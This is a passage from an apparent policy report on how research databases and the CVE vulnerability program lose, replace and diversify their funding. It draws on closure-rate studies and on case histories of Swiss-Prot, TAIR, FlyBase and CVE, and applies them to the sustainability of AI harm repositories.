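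Their yearly rate of 1.07% is probably too low. The calculation treats all 3,751 repositories as if they had been running for 23 years, although launches worldwide peaked as late as 2012. If the average was nearer 12 years, the rate would be about 2%. They also forecast that another 442 will close by 2034, but their own rate gives about 300. Of the collections devoted to a subject, 33% were dead, compared with 20% of university ones, and an AI harm repository is more like a subject collection.

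| Study | What counted as dead | Share dead | Approximate yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attwood and colleagues | Dead | 62% of 326 in 18 years | 5% |
| Attwood and colleagues, stricter count | Dead or no longer updated | 77% of 326 in 18 years | 8% |
| Imker's 2018 census | No published address leads to the data | 57 percentage points in 15 years | 5.5% |
| Finkelstein and colleagues | Unreachable or missing its data | 35% of 518 after about 8 years | 5% |
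| Dowding and colleagues | No sign of activity | Nearly half of 118 in 5 years | 13%, perhaps 8% |
| Strecker and colleagues | Registered end date, confirmed by hand | 6.2% of 3,069, mostly since 2012 | 0.6% to 1% |
| Macgregor and Davidson | Web address fails | 22% of 3,751 in up to 23 years | 1% to 2% |

### What the survivors have in common

Most of the databases that survived in Attwood and colleagues' sample were important to their institution's main work and had core funding from it. This is probably the most useful finding for anyone choosing an institution to host a repository, but it doesn't prove that the funding kept the databases running, because institutions are also more likely to fund a database that is already doing well.

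Finkelstein and colleagues tried to separate such influences statistically. In a simple comparison, 62.6% of government-funded databases were still accessible, against 73.5% of the rest. The difference disappeared once they adjusted for citations, the authors' publication records, the university's rank and other factors. But government funding could still have a large effect in either direction, since the confidence interval runs from cutting the odds of survival by almost two thirds to nearly tripling them.

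Citations did predict survival. Articles about accessible databases had 26 citations on average, compared with 12 for those offline. Imker found the same pattern, with 80% of the most cited quarter still available, compared with 44% of the least cited quarter. Popularity may well make it easier to raise money for a database. But people also stop citing a database once it has gone, and both studies counted citations up to about the time they checked the websites, so closure could explain some of the low counts.

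A scientific database can last a long time on one source of money. Imker's 2020 study looked at 67 long-lived databases, 63 of which named their funders in a recent article. Of these 63, 39 named more than one funder, while 24 (38%) named only one and had still stayed online for more than 15 years. Governments were the only type of funder for 34 of the 63, and the US National Institutes of Health supported 29. The study can't show whether databases with a single funder are more likely to fail, because its sample contains no dead databases to compare with.

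Limited evidence suggests that database closures are linked to grant cycles. Dowding and colleagues found that closure rates peaked after 5, 15 and 25 years of activity, which they connect with the five-year grants common in Europe and the United States. If grants were the whole explanation, there should also be peaks at 10 and 20 years. Few databases reach 25 years, so one or two closures could produce the last peak. The researchers recorded grant names and numbers where they could find them, but their analysis used only whether any funding information existed, so it doesn't match closures to the end of particular grants.

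Their idea is still plausible, and at least one funder has moved away from short grants. The Geoinformatics program of the US National Science Foundation used to support scientific databases for three years at a time. It now offers three years to build up a new resource, up to ten years of main support through separate competitive awards, and three years to wind down. The last stage pays for an orderly closure, which an ordinary project grant does not ensure.

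Strecker and colleagues found no reason for the closure of 120 of the 191 closed repositories they studied. Among the other 71, the most common reason, which applied to 37, was that the host had reorganized or considered the job done. Funding cuts accounted for 27 and security incidents for two. Some of the reorganizations were probably about money too. Still, even an operator with a secure host should worry about restructuring as well as budget cuts.

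None of these studies measured whether the records were accurate or even-handed, so a database whose editors softened entries to keep a sponsor would count as a success in all of them.

### Where the data go

A database can close without losing its contents. Of the 191 closed repositories in Strecker and colleagues' sample, 84 (44%) had passed their data to another repository, and 23 kept limited access. For 90 (47%), there was no sign of either, so the data may be gone.

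Advance promises don't always protect data. The repository BIIACS held a formal certificate of trustworthiness and had told the certifying body of its "commitment to maintain the perpetuity of the data". It closed in 2018, five years after certification. The data are no longer on its website, nobody has named a successor, and the permanent identifiers it issued have stopped working. Handing data to another repository doesn't always protect them either. In three cases the repository that took over the data later closed too, and in one of those the data can't be traced any further.

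People also keep citing material after it has disappeared. Macgregor and Davidson found 12,040 scholarly works that referred to material in dead repositories. Of the 10,375 with reliable dates, 2,801 (27%) were published after the repository had disappeared. The citing authors may have saved their own copies and never checked the link. AI policy reports that cite incidents by number could have the same problem.

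The Neptune Sandbox Berlin database seems to have been rescued without anyone planning it. It records which fossil plankton turn up in cores drilled from the deep seabed. It has hundreds of thousands of records covering thousands of species, according to *NSB ~ Neptune Sandbox Berlin*, and scientists use it to study how sea life responded to past changes in climate. A single expert maintained it at Berlin's natural history museum, with funding in only 16 of the years since 1990. Dowding and colleagues nevertheless credit it with 30 years of activity, among the longest in their survey.

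On 18 October 2023, a cyberattack hit large parts of the Museum für Naturkunde's digital infrastructure and forced the museum into emergency operation. The attackers also copied data, including personal details, and published some of it that December. Scientists lost access to Neptune, and users of other databases that had drawn on its records could no longer trace those records properly to their source. Dowding and colleagues blame the museum's inadequate safeguards on a lack of money and technical support.

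Thirteen days after the attack, Johan Renaudie of the museum put a copy of Neptune on Zenodo, a free public archive. The first upload to *Archive of Neptune (NSB) database backups* (Renaudie, 2023) contained the database as it stood in March 2017. A second upload the next day contained a version from 5 June 2023, so users lost at most four and a half months of changes. The files total 119 megabytes, less than many short videos.

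Restoring the service took much longer than posting the files. The museum was still reporting on rebuilding its systems in September 2024. In May 2025, Renaudie released a new version of *NSBcompanion*, software for retrieving Neptune's data. In February 2026, Dowding and colleagues still described the recovery as under way.

An AI harm repository could protect its existing records in the same way, at almost no cost, by regularly depositing a full copy with an archive it doesn't run. The AI Incident Database's free bulk downloads already give it much of this protection. If the OECD monitor's servers and backups both failed, outsiders could rebuild only the parts they had saved.

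### What the rates mean for AI repositories

A repository with a 5% annual risk of closing has a 60% chance of lasting ten years. At 8% the chance falls to 43%, and at 13% to 25%. The 8% rate seems a reasonable starting point for an AI harm repository that needs continuous editing. It is only a starting point, because most of the databases it is based on belong to universities and public institutes and describe genes or proteins, not companies that can hire lawyers.

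The OECD's monitor looks safer than average because it has an established host, provided that the host continues to treat it as part of its main work. A small nonprofit has no such backing, so its database probably has a worse than average chance of surviving. Volunteers can partly make up for this. Dowding and colleagues found that fossil databases had lasted more than 20 years in three ways: one or two devoted people with cheap hosting, a merger into a larger cooperative, or contributions from hundreds of volunteers. Their account is descriptive and doesn't show how many databases tried the same things and failed. Relying on one or two people also works only until they retire or change jobs.

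Software now does much of the sorting that human curators used to do, which makes databases cheaper to run, but there is little evidence that it helps them last longer. In the one relevant comparison, Finkelstein and colleagues found that 63% of databases with mainly computer-generated data were still accessible, against 67.5% of those that people had curated by hand, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Those databases date from 2016 or earlier, though, and today's language models can do far more of an editor's work.

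The survival of one AI repository is also linked to the survival of others. The MIT tracker depends on the AI Incident Database for its records, and a fall in charitable or industry money for AI safety could hit several operators in the same year. If five repositories each had a 43% chance of lasting ten years and their fates were unconnected, the chance of losing all five in that time would be about 6%. Because their fates are connected, the real chance is higher, though nobody has the data to say by how much.

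## Case histories: how biological databases lost and replaced their funding

Case histories show what an operator can do when a funder leaves, which closure rates do not. Swiss-Prot, The Arabidopsis Information Resource (TAIR) and FlyBase each lost the grant that paid for most of their work, and all three are still running. The Protein Data Bank changed operators without closing. Like the AI Incident Database, the first three depend on curators, who read published material and decide what to record, so most of the money goes to salaries and a cheaper server would save little.

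### Swiss-Prot: companies paid, then governments

Swiss-Prot is a database of proteins, the molecules that carry out most functions in living cells. A group at the University of Geneva started it in 1986 and later developed it with the European Bioinformatics Institute (EBI) in England. A research grant from the Swiss National Science Foundation paid for the Geneva work until 1996.

Around 1994, Swiss officials decided that money meant for national projects shouldn't support an international database, and they told the Swiss-Prot group to apply to the European Union instead. Expasy's *SWISS-PROT should have been 10 years old in July 1996* (1996), an appeal on the group's own web server, reports that the EU's scientific reviewers liked the proposal but officials above them rejected it, apparently because they thought it would pay only for new features. The Swiss government had money ready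 but could not release it without the EU's approval. With two months of salaries left, the group announced that Swiss-Prot would close on June 30, 1996.

Two drug companies were interested in turning Swiss-Prot into a private database. The group disliked the idea but saw no choice if the alternative was closure. The core work in Geneva cost less than $500,000 a year, so a company could have made one of biology's most widely used references private for a fairly small sum.

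Scientists responded quickly. By early June, more than 1,500 people and institutions in 39 countries had sent messages of support, and the government of Geneva had agreed to pay until the end of the year, according to Expasy's *SWISS-PROT funding crisis* (1996). Companies, which accounted for about a quarter of US visits to the server, were slower to help. The first corporate gift, $20,000 from Millennium Pharmaceuticals, would have paid for little more than two weeks of the Geneva work.

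*Bioinformatics on a national scale* recounts that interim funding kept Swiss-Prot going for two years. In March 1998, five researchers founded the SIB Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics, a nonprofit foundation through which the Swiss government could pay half of Swiss-Prot's costs. A new company, Geneva Bioinformatics, had to raise the other half by selling licenses. DDBJ (1998), a DNA database in Japan, told its users that companies would pay an annual fee from September, while academics still paid nothing.

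*Funding knowledgebases* (Gabella, Durinx and Appel, 2018) reports that license fees ranged from €2,500 for a small company to €90,000 for the largest. The income "greatly exceeded" the government's share. By 2004 the group had grown to 80 people, and the database had more than quadrupled in six years. The paper puts the annual budget during the license period at about €8 million. That is far above the 1996 figure for Geneva, probably because of this growth.

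Swiss-Prot then gave up the licenses, although they were bringing in more money than planned. SIB and EBI joined with the American Protein Information Resource to form the UniProt consortium, which won a grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The data became free for everyone again. Gabella and colleagues date this change to 2002 in one place and 2004 in another.

By about 2017, UniProt cost around €15 million a year. The Swiss government paid 38.7%, the NIH 32.5%, the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EBI's parent organization) 25.4%, and other sources 3.4%. Funder concentration was therefore about 0.32, about the same as with three equal funders. Without the NIH's almost €5 million a year, UniProt would still have struggled, but the two European funders would have kept more than half of the work going.

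### TAIR: nearly everyone pays, and the data become free after a year

TAIR collects what scientists know about the genes of *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small weed used as the standard laboratory plant. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for almost all of it from 1999. The journalist Bob Grant reports in *Plant Data, for a Price* that the grant was at one time $1.6 million a year.

In 2009 the NSF renewed TAIR's grant for the last time. TAIR would get level funding for a year, then 75%, 50% and 25% of that amount over the next three years, and nothing after August 31, 2013. If the first year's funding was $1.6 million, the last year's was $400,000. TAIR's users wrote letters, as Swiss-Prot's had, but the letters had no effect. According to TAIR's *Historical Record of Discussion on Transition to Subscriptions* (2013), an NSF policy barred the responsible officers from reading them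 until the decision was final.

The NSF suggested subscriptions. TAIR's staff resisted and in 2010 asked companies for voluntary sponsorship instead. Dow AgroSciences and Syngenta signed up, but sponsorship never came close to replacing the grant. Reiser, Berardini and colleagues concluded from this experience in *Sustainable funding for biocuration* (2016) that voluntary payment always brings in less than required payment and penalizes "good citizens". The NSF and a British research council funded a new portal, Araport, but it mostly displayed data that other groups had to find the money to produce, and it relied on TAIR for curated gene summaries.

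In 2013 TAIR's four remaining staff members founded a nonprofit, Phoenix Bioinformatics, to run the database on subscriptions. They sold subscriptions to companies first and required academics to subscribe from April 2014.

They first considered charging universities by size, as many journals do, but size predicted use poorly. Florida State University is large but used TAIR little, while the much smaller Dartmouth College used it heavily. So they counted a year of visits from 685 institutions and sorted the institutions into four tiers. They set prices by multiplying a subscriber's share of all usage by the income TAIR needed. If TAIR needed $1 million, a university with 0.3% of the usage would start at $3,000. Consortia and countries got a discount, partly because a single contract is less work and partly because it covers students who would never subscribe on their own.

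People who didn't pay could still view a few pages of recent data each month. Students on courses that used TAIR and researchers in the poorest countries had free access. Subscribers saw new data every week. After a year, TAIR released the data to everyone, which let other databases keep reusing them.

| | Before subscriptions | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | $1.6 million at one time | $860,000 within a year |
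| Main payers | The NSF, almost alone | 2 countries, 4 consortia, 146 institutions, 240 individuals and 10 companies |
| Visits, September 1 to November 7 | 401,471 in 2013 | 392,242 in 2015 |
| People contributing gene annotations in a year | 97 | 123 |

Visits fell by only 2.3%, and page views rose. This is encouraging, but Reiser and colleagues worked for Phoenix and measured total traffic, which doesn't show who stopped visiting. Visits had also been growing before the change, so the fair comparison is with the number TAIR would have had without a paywall. In September 2015, about half of the internet addresses used to reach TAIR belonged to subscribing institutions.

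Subscriptions made TAIR much less dependent on any one payer. Governments provided 27% of the subscription income, universities and other nonprofit institutions 55%, companies 16% and individuals 2%. Even if China had paid the whole government share, the concentration of TAIR's funding would probably have been below 0.1, compared with nearly 1 when the NSF funded it. Academic institutions renewed their subscriptions 98% of the time.

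The early critics were partly right. Eric Lyons, a plant biologist at Berkeley, warned in 2009 that subscriptions to TAIR wouldn't save the public money, because they would only move the cost from one grant to many. Most of the subscription income did come from universities and governments. He also predicted that researchers would stop sending in data and that TAIR would eventually shut down as a result, but neither has happened.

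TAIR still runs on subscriptions, with institutional tiers ranging from fewer than 1,000 paid page views a year to 10,000 or more. A researcher without a subscription gets 50 free usage units a year after linking a researcher identifier. Historically Black and tribal colleges in the United States, and institutions in lower-income countries, can request free access. TAIR's *Celebrating 25 years of The Arabidopsis Information Resource* reports more than 40,000 registered users in 2024 and over 3 million page views a month in 2023. It also describes new software and a project to revise the annotation of the whole *Arabidopsis* genome, so the subscriptions seem to pay for more than maintenance.

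### FlyBase: a grant lost over somebody else's dispute

FlyBase is the fruit fly counterpart to TAIR, the *Arabidopsis* database, and more than 4,000 laboratories have relied on it. Curators and programmers at Harvard, Indiana University, the University of New Mexico and the University of Cambridge maintained it. An NIH institute funded it from 1992 through a grant to Harvard. The latest renewal, worth about $2 million a year, was due to run until January 2029.

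In May 2025 the US government cancelled FlyBase's grant along with billions of dollars in other funding for Harvard, which it accused of failing to confront discrimination and antisemitism on campus. Norbert Perrimon, the Harvard geneticist who led the project, told The Transmitter (*FlyBase funding squashed amid Harvard grant terminations*) that FlyBase was in trouble only because its money passed through the university. The grant made up about 90% of FlyBase's funding, which alone puts its funding concentration at 0.81 or higher.

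Having four sites gave FlyBase little protection. Harvard held the grant and passed part of it to the other three as subawards, so all four lost their money at once. FlyBase had begun collecting voluntary user fees a few years earlier, but these were recorded as extra income on the federal grant and were frozen with it. A separate account outside the grant might have kept the fees available.

Harvard kept paying the staff for a few months. In August its Faculty of Arts and Sciences turned down Perrimon's request for more money. He had applied to a program that supports only the faculty's own senior and tenure-track professors, but his main appointment is at the medical school, as The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Funding Cuts Endanger the Massive Fruit Fly Database* explains. Harvard laid off eight people, about a third of the FlyBase team, and the University of New Mexico laid off its curator.

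The other two sites found money sooner, according to FlyBase (2025). Cambridge raised enough for one to two years from European fly researchers, the university and the Wellcome Trust, a British health research charity. Indiana covered a year with a professor's reserve funds and an NIH supplement to a fly stock center. The Transmitter's *Fly database secures funding for another year, but future remains in flux* reported that the US teams had raised about $150,000 by October. That would replace the cancelled grant for about four weeks. A donor who had read the news coverage also made a large gift. Altogether, FlyBase had enough to keep its remaining staff for a year.

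Payment systems caused a further delay. Many laboratories can't donate grant money but can pay an invoice, so FlyBase needed a way to issue invoices. It was working on this in August, but in October neither its American nor its British team had a system ready, and it asked users to be patient (FlyBase, 2025). TAIR had four years of warning before its grant ended and still didn't start charging academics until 2014. An operator that wants user fees as a fallback should probably set up a way to collect them before it needs the money.

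A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the government had acted unconstitutionally in cutting off Harvard's funding, but FlyBase's grant did not return immediately. *FlyBase Funding* (2026), from the partner project Virtual Fly Brain, reported in March that the NIH institute had restored funding for the American teams but not the subaward to Cambridge, whose curators did most of the work of adding new data.

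By July 2026 the Cambridge team was asking laboratories for $250 a year for each fly researcher. At that rate, 8,000 researchers would have to pay to match the original $2 million, of which Cambridge received only part. The team warns that without regular contributions FlyBase will stay frozen. FlyBase has remained free, so an ordinary visitor might not notice the damage until the newest papers were missing.

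The long-term plan is to merge FlyBase into the Alliance of Genome Resources, which combines databases for several laboratory species. This should cut duplicated costs. But the same NIH institute funds the Alliance, so the merger does little to reduce dependence on the US government.

### The Protein Data Bank: a new operator and partners with their own money

The Protein Data Bank holds the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules. Scientists deposit the structures, and staff check them. Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, ran it from 1971. In 1998, after a competition, the US funders gave the job to the Research Collaboratory for Structural Bioinformatics, a consortium led by Rutgers University. The archive stayed free and kept its existing entries.

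The new operator joined partners in Europe and Japan in 2003 to form the Worldwide Protein Data Bank. Each partner raises its own money and processes structures from its own region, and all distribute the same archive. By 2018 there were four partners, and Gabella and colleagues list seven federal sponsors for the American database alone.

Those seven sponsors offer less protection than seven independent ones would, because they all belong to one government, and five or six could cut their budgets in the same year. The foreign partners are the better safeguard. If the American operator lost its funding, they would still have the data, trained staff and income that didn't pass through the United States. FlyBase's Cambridge team had the data and the staff, but its core money came through Harvard.

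The 1998 handover was orderly partly because the funders still wanted the database and were willing to pay a successor to run it. A competition for a new operator does not help when the only funder has lost interest, as happened with TAIR.

### Six ways to pay

Gabella and colleagues compared twelve funding models for openness, fairness and stability. They didn't rate how much influence the funder has over content, which is a minor worry for protein databases but a serious one for AI incident databases. The last column below is therefore a judgment of that influence, based on who could plausibly put pressure on the operator.

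| Source of money | Stability | Openness | Influence over content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | Usually three to five years, but a government can cancel sooner | Free to everyone | Low for single records, though reviewers reward new features over upkeep |
| Subscriptions | Good while users renew | Partly closed | Low with hundreds of subscribers, high with a few large ones |
| Company licenses | Depends on commercial demand | Usually free for academics, restricted for companies | Grows with the largest licensee's share |
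| Membership | Fairly steady, but often too small | Free, or better for members | Depends on whether members vote on the rules |
| Donations | Fast in a crisis, uncertain afterward | Free to everyone | Low with many small donors, high with one large donor |
| Endowment | Best, once somebody has raised it | Free to everyone | Low unless the donor keeps a seat on the board |

Membership dues alone rarely seem to be enough. Reiser and colleagues note that dues paid for about a third of the costs of arXiv, a free archive of physics and mathematics papers, and its host university covered the rest. Some membership schemes also restrict access. The Inter-university Consortium for Political and Social Research, an archive of social science data, gives members privileges that others don't get.

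An endowment takes a lot of capital, which is why none of the four databases relies on one. An operator that spends 4% of its endowment each year would need $50 million to replace FlyBase's $2 million grant, or $12.5 million to run a repository that costs $500,000 a year. A small nonprofit would struggle to raise $12.5 million, but a single rich donor could give it, and could not then threaten to withhold a renewal.

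Companies and governments can also fund research jointly. The Structural Genomics Consortium, which works out protein structures, had 13 public and private funders, including the drug companies GlaxoSmithKline, Merck and Novartis. The funders chose which proteins the laboratories studied but got no early access to the results. Gabella and colleagues rate this model well for openness and fairness, and for proteins that seems right. An AI harm repository could not safely copy it, because if developers chose which incidents were investigated in detail, they could steer attention away from their own products without altering any records.

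### Recognition without a budget

Gabella and colleagues considered twelve models and favored the "infrastructure model", which nobody had yet tried for these databases. Research funders would divide a fixed share of their grant budgets among the most important databases, which is the kind of compulsion that Neylon described. They estimated that the world's core life science databases cost about €190 million a year. Five large funders spent about €21 billion a year on the life sciences, so 0.9% of that spending would be enough.

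The Global Biodata Coalition, a forum of research funders, has published a list of Global Core Biodata Resources, the databases whose loss would do most harm to research worldwide. Being listed does not bring funding with it. *The missing link in FAIR data policy* (Poveda, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that recognition has led to neither new funding programs nor larger budgets. Several databases on the list have lost major sources of income, and the Wellcome Trust has ended its competitive funding for such resources.

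Poveda and colleagues have a stake in their proposal, because several of them work at SIB, which helps to run UniProt and would benefit from the 1% share they ask for. Their article is a commentary and doesn't compare listed databases with similar unlisted ones, so the list may have prevented some cuts. Still, SIB researchers made almost the same request in 2018 and were repeating it eight years later.

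Official recognition could easily distract the operators of AI repositories as well. If a government or international body named a repository as a trusted source, its operator would have more users, higher costs and more complaints from the companies in its records. Unless the endorsement came with budgeted funding, the operator would be worse off.

### What four survivors can and can't prove

All four databases were famous before their funding troubles began, and all four survived. Their histories show that a funding arrangement can work but not how often it does, because a database that tried subscriptions and failed is unlikely to have published an account of it. Most of the databases in Attwood and colleagues' 18-year count shut down, and few of them could have drawn thousands of letters or a donor who had read about them in the news.

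The databases' operators also wrote much of the record. Swiss-Prot's group described its crisis while appealing for money, and TAIR's staff judged the success of a plan that paid their salaries. FlyBase's history has somewhat better independent support, from newspapers and partner projects.

Case histories are stronger evidence about mechanisms. One case is enough to show that fees recorded as income on a grant can be frozen along with the grant. Other databases besides FlyBase are also in difficulty. Imker's *Sustainability during instability* (2025) examined nine long-lived life science databases that had received US federal money. Some had already seen sudden cuts in support, and staff were spending time looking for money instead of maintaining data.

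An AI harm repository may find TAIR's funding model hard to copy. TAIR replaced a single funder with hundreds and kept most of its traffic, but it had a large group of institutions that needed it. Based on 2015 figures, each subscribing university or institute paid an average of roughly $3,200 a year. If only thirty institutions were willing to pay for an AI repository, each would have to pay almost $29,000 to raise the same $860,000, and losing two or three would hurt its budget. Plant biologists also had no good substitute for TAIR, whereas a compliance department that finds one AI incident database too expensive can search the news or use another collection.

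TAIR's one-year delay would do more harm in a database of AI incidents. Information about a gene's function is just as useful to a biologist a year later, but a warning that an AI medical scribe falsely records drug use is most useful while doctors are still deciding whether to buy the product. An AI repository could more safely publish every record immediately, charge for detailed technical analyses, and make older analyses free.

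The larger difference is that the companies paying for biological databases want them to be accurate, whereas an AI developer can lose sales or a lawsuit over an accurate record of its own failures. A seed company that subscribes to TAIR needs the entry on a gene to be correct because it may spend years breeding a crop based on it. Drug companies had the same reason to want Swiss-Prot accurate. Money from these companies carried little risk of capture because a false entry would have cost them more than it could have earned them.

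Insurers and organizations that buy AI systems are closer to the seed company, since they lose money when a record understates a product's harms. They would be safer customers than developers, though nobody has shown that enough of them would pay. Fly researchers donate to FlyBase because many of them use it every day and their experiments stall without it. Most people who consult an AI harm repository could probably work the next day without it, so an emergency appeal would probably raise less.

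## Case histories: databases that depend on one government

FlyBase lost most of its income when one government cancelled a single grant. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the main public list of software flaws, has relied on the same government since 1999, and far more people depend on it. CVE also resembles an AI harm repository more closely than any protein database does, because it records failures in commercial products that the makers might prefer to keep quiet.

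### One number for each flaw

CVE gives every publicly known flaw its own identifier, such as CVE-2024-43573 for a bug in Microsoft Windows. Without shared numbers, a security team that received a vendor's warning, a scanner's report and a government alert would have to work out whether all three concerned the same flaw. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), compared CVE to the Dewey Decimal System in libraries (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025).

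No single office could number all the flaws, so the program delegates most of the work to CVE Numbering Authorities, which include software companies, research groups and national agencies. Each assigns identifiers and publishes records within its own area. There were 453 authorities in spring 2025, according to *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program*, and more than 530 by August 2026, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). Groups of authorities answer to a "Root", which helps organizations join and checks the quality of their records. CISA and MITRE, the nonprofit contractor that runs the program, are at the top of this hierarchy.

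Delegation has let CVE grow without a huge central staff, but it also means that companies often write the official records of flaws in their own products. CISA (2025) acknowledges that software firms have to choose between telling their customers about a flaw and avoiding damage to their sales or reputation. An AI harm repository could also grow quickly by letting developers file their own incidents, but other people would need the power to file the incidents that developers left out.

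The CVE Board, MITRE and CISA share control of the CVE Program. By the program's own description, the board oversees operations and sets the strategic direction, while MITRE provides administrative support and maintains the infrastructure. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, funds the program. In practice, the 24-member board is largely advisory and MITRE has the final say over operations, according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). The board includes employees of Microsoft, Cisco and Broadcom, whose products appear in the CVE list. Critics of the program's dependence on the US government sometimes overlook how large a role it already gives industry.

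### April 15 and 16, 2025

On April 15, 2025, MITRE vice president Yosry Barsoum warned the board by letter that the company's contract to run CVE would expire the next day. The letter leaked almost immediately, according to runZero's *CVE Marches On* (2025), a board member's account of the two days. CVE's users therefore had about one day's warning, compared with four years for TAIR's staff. Barsoum expected a break in service to harm national vulnerability databases, security tools and the teams that respond to attacks. MITRE told KrebsOnSecurity that existing records would stay online but none would be added after April 16.

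Several people close to the program told KrebsOnSecurity that its funding had previously been in doubt until the last minute. This time people took the threat seriously because CISA was facing deep cuts to its budget and staff.

A group of board members responded by announcing the CVE Foundation, a nonprofit that would take over the program. They had been working on the idea for about a year, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program*. In their announcement, quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025), they argued that relying on "a single government sponsor" put both the program's survival and its neutrality in doubt. The CVE Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* names seven board members among its supporters and calls for many funders instead of one.

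The foundation had people who knew the program well, but no announced source of money. On its first day, its website had only one press release. Within days it received hundreds of emails offering encouragement or financial support. The offers of money might have provided a budget over several months, but they couldn't have paid for a service due to stop that night.

Late on April 15, CISA had already used an option in MITRE's contract to extend the work by 11 months. CADE's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months* puts the value of the whole contract, not just the extension, at $57.8 million, with options running to March 2026. KrebsOnSecurity found an award of about $40 million for the previous year. MITRE's contract also covered related work, such as a catalog of common types of software weakness, so neither figure is the cost of CVE alone. Anyone building a replacement fund would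 first need to know the program's annual operating budget, which is not public, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*.

CISA later disputed that money had been the problem. Matt Hartman, then its acting head of cybersecurity, called the episode "a contract administration issue" that the agency had resolved before the contract lapsed. The contract supports this, since it had an unused option that let CISA extend it without finding a new contractor or drafting new terms. Kent Landfield, a board member since 1999 and an officer of the foundation, told Inside Cybersecurity that the problem was not solved, because one organization still funded everything.

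Both accounts can be right. The government probably never decided to stop paying for CVE, but a delay in its paperwork would have stopped new records just as a budget cut would. CVE had a funder concentration of 1, and MITRE's letter suggests the program had no reserve or second funder to cover even a short gap.

### A secure budget and a secret contract

In September 2025 CISA argued that it should stay in charge of CVE rather than hand it to a private body. It promised to keep the data free and said it was looking at other sources of funding. In *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*, Andersen, a senior CISA official, called CISA a "neutral steward" and warned against fragmentation and industry capture. He was defending his own agency's role, so the claim of neutrality needs support from independent sources.

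The Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, proposed instead to split the program in two. An international body with several funders would assign the identifiers and keep the catalog, and each government would add whatever services it wanted. Everyone needs the same identifiers, but American and European regulators may reasonably want different advice about which flaws to fix first.

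CISA kept control, and the immediate threat to CVE's funding passed. In January 2026 the CVE Board (2026) heard that there would be no "funding cliff" in March, when the extension was due to end. Pete Allor, a board member and co-founder of the foundation, told CSO Online that CVE had previously competed for whatever was left over in CISA's budget and now had protected money, which he called "a huge change". The foundation began to reconsider its purpose.

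At the same January meeting, a member again asked to see MITRE's contract with CISA, and MITRE's secretariat again said it could not provide the contract. An anonymous source described the deal to CSO Online as "a mystery contract with a mystery number". CSO Online also reported that a freedom of information request for the contract had gone unanswered. The minutes of another CVE Board meeting record that the government denied a board member's request about MITRE's work and pay because the request lacked detail.

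The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the status of CVE's intellectual property is also unclear from outside. Users don't know whether a successor could take over the name and software if MITRE lost the contract, or what the contract lets CISA demand. Nobody has shown that CISA used the contract to distort a record, but the board members best placed to check could not read the terms.

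In 2026 two Democratic representatives, Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides, proposed an amendment that would write CVE into federal law and create a 15-member board to set its policies and priorities. Government Executive reports that the House Rules Committee did not select the amendment, so the full House never voted on it. Lindsey Cerkovnik, whose CISA office helped oversee CVE, liked the idea of legal recognition but feared that the rules would be too rigid. Her example was a new pilot in which selected AI companies will assign CVE numbers to flaws they find using their own models. A law that fixed who could join or sit on the board might have made such a pilot harder to run.

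Her objection is fair, but the flexibility that lets CISA start a pilot quickly also lets a future CISA leadership shrink the program quickly. A short law could require the government to keep CVE running and free, and to publish the contract, without specifying who does what.

The program's troubles have since shifted from money to volume. AI tools are finding flaws faster than people used to. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reported more than 67,000 new CVE records by mid-September and a forecast of 96,000 for the year. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the total had passed 100,000 by November 18. If both counted the same way, records were added about twice as fast after mid-September as before.

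CISA published a plan in September for better CVE records. Starks (2026) reported in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that experts were skeptical, partly because the agency had not released the baseline measurements needed to judge progress. A month later, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* that Cerkovnik was leaving. Secure funding for MITRE doesn't guarantee that experienced people will stay at CISA to supervise it.

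### Why the alternatives still use CVE numbers

The 2025 scare caused unease in Europe, where some people didn't want to send technical data straight to a program funded by the US government, according to CSO Online's anonymous source. There was talk of amending the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, to make it refer to an identifier managed by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

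So far ENISA has mostly worked within the CVE program. It became a numbering authority in 2024 and a Root in November 2025, and in August 2026 it said it wanted to join CISA and MITRE at the top level. About a fifth of the numbering authorities are European. ENISA also runs a European Vulnerability Database, but that database relies on CVE identifiers.

GCVE, a decentralized alternative to CVE, has its own numbering authorities and publishes its own technical standards. On July 31, 2026, it added a standard format for reporting that someone has seen a flaw in the wild (GCVE, 2026). But one of its projects lets people propose corrections to CVE records under matching identifiers, so GCVE still depends partly on CVE.

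A list of identifiers is useful because everybody uses the same one, and two rival lists would bring back the confusion that CVE was meant to end. In 2025 VulnCheck, a commercial firm that sells information about vulnerabilities, reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the system faltered. That would have helped for a while. But hundreds of organizations agree on who issues the next number, and copying the records wouldn't transfer that agreement to a new issuer.

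The Protein Data Bank is better protected because its foreign partners bring their own money. CVE has spread the work across more than 530 organizations, but one government still pays the central costs. If ENISA paid for some of the shared infrastructure and could run it alone for a few months, CVE would be much harder to shut down.

AI harm repositories don't share a numbering system, so each one is easier to replace, but a researcher who moves from the AI Incident Database to the OECD's monitor has to match the events by hand.

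### The database that stayed online and got worse

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, runs the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). NIST adds to each CVE record what a security team needs to act on it, such as a severity score and a list of affected products. NIST calls this work enrichment, and it resembles the way editors classify AI incidents.

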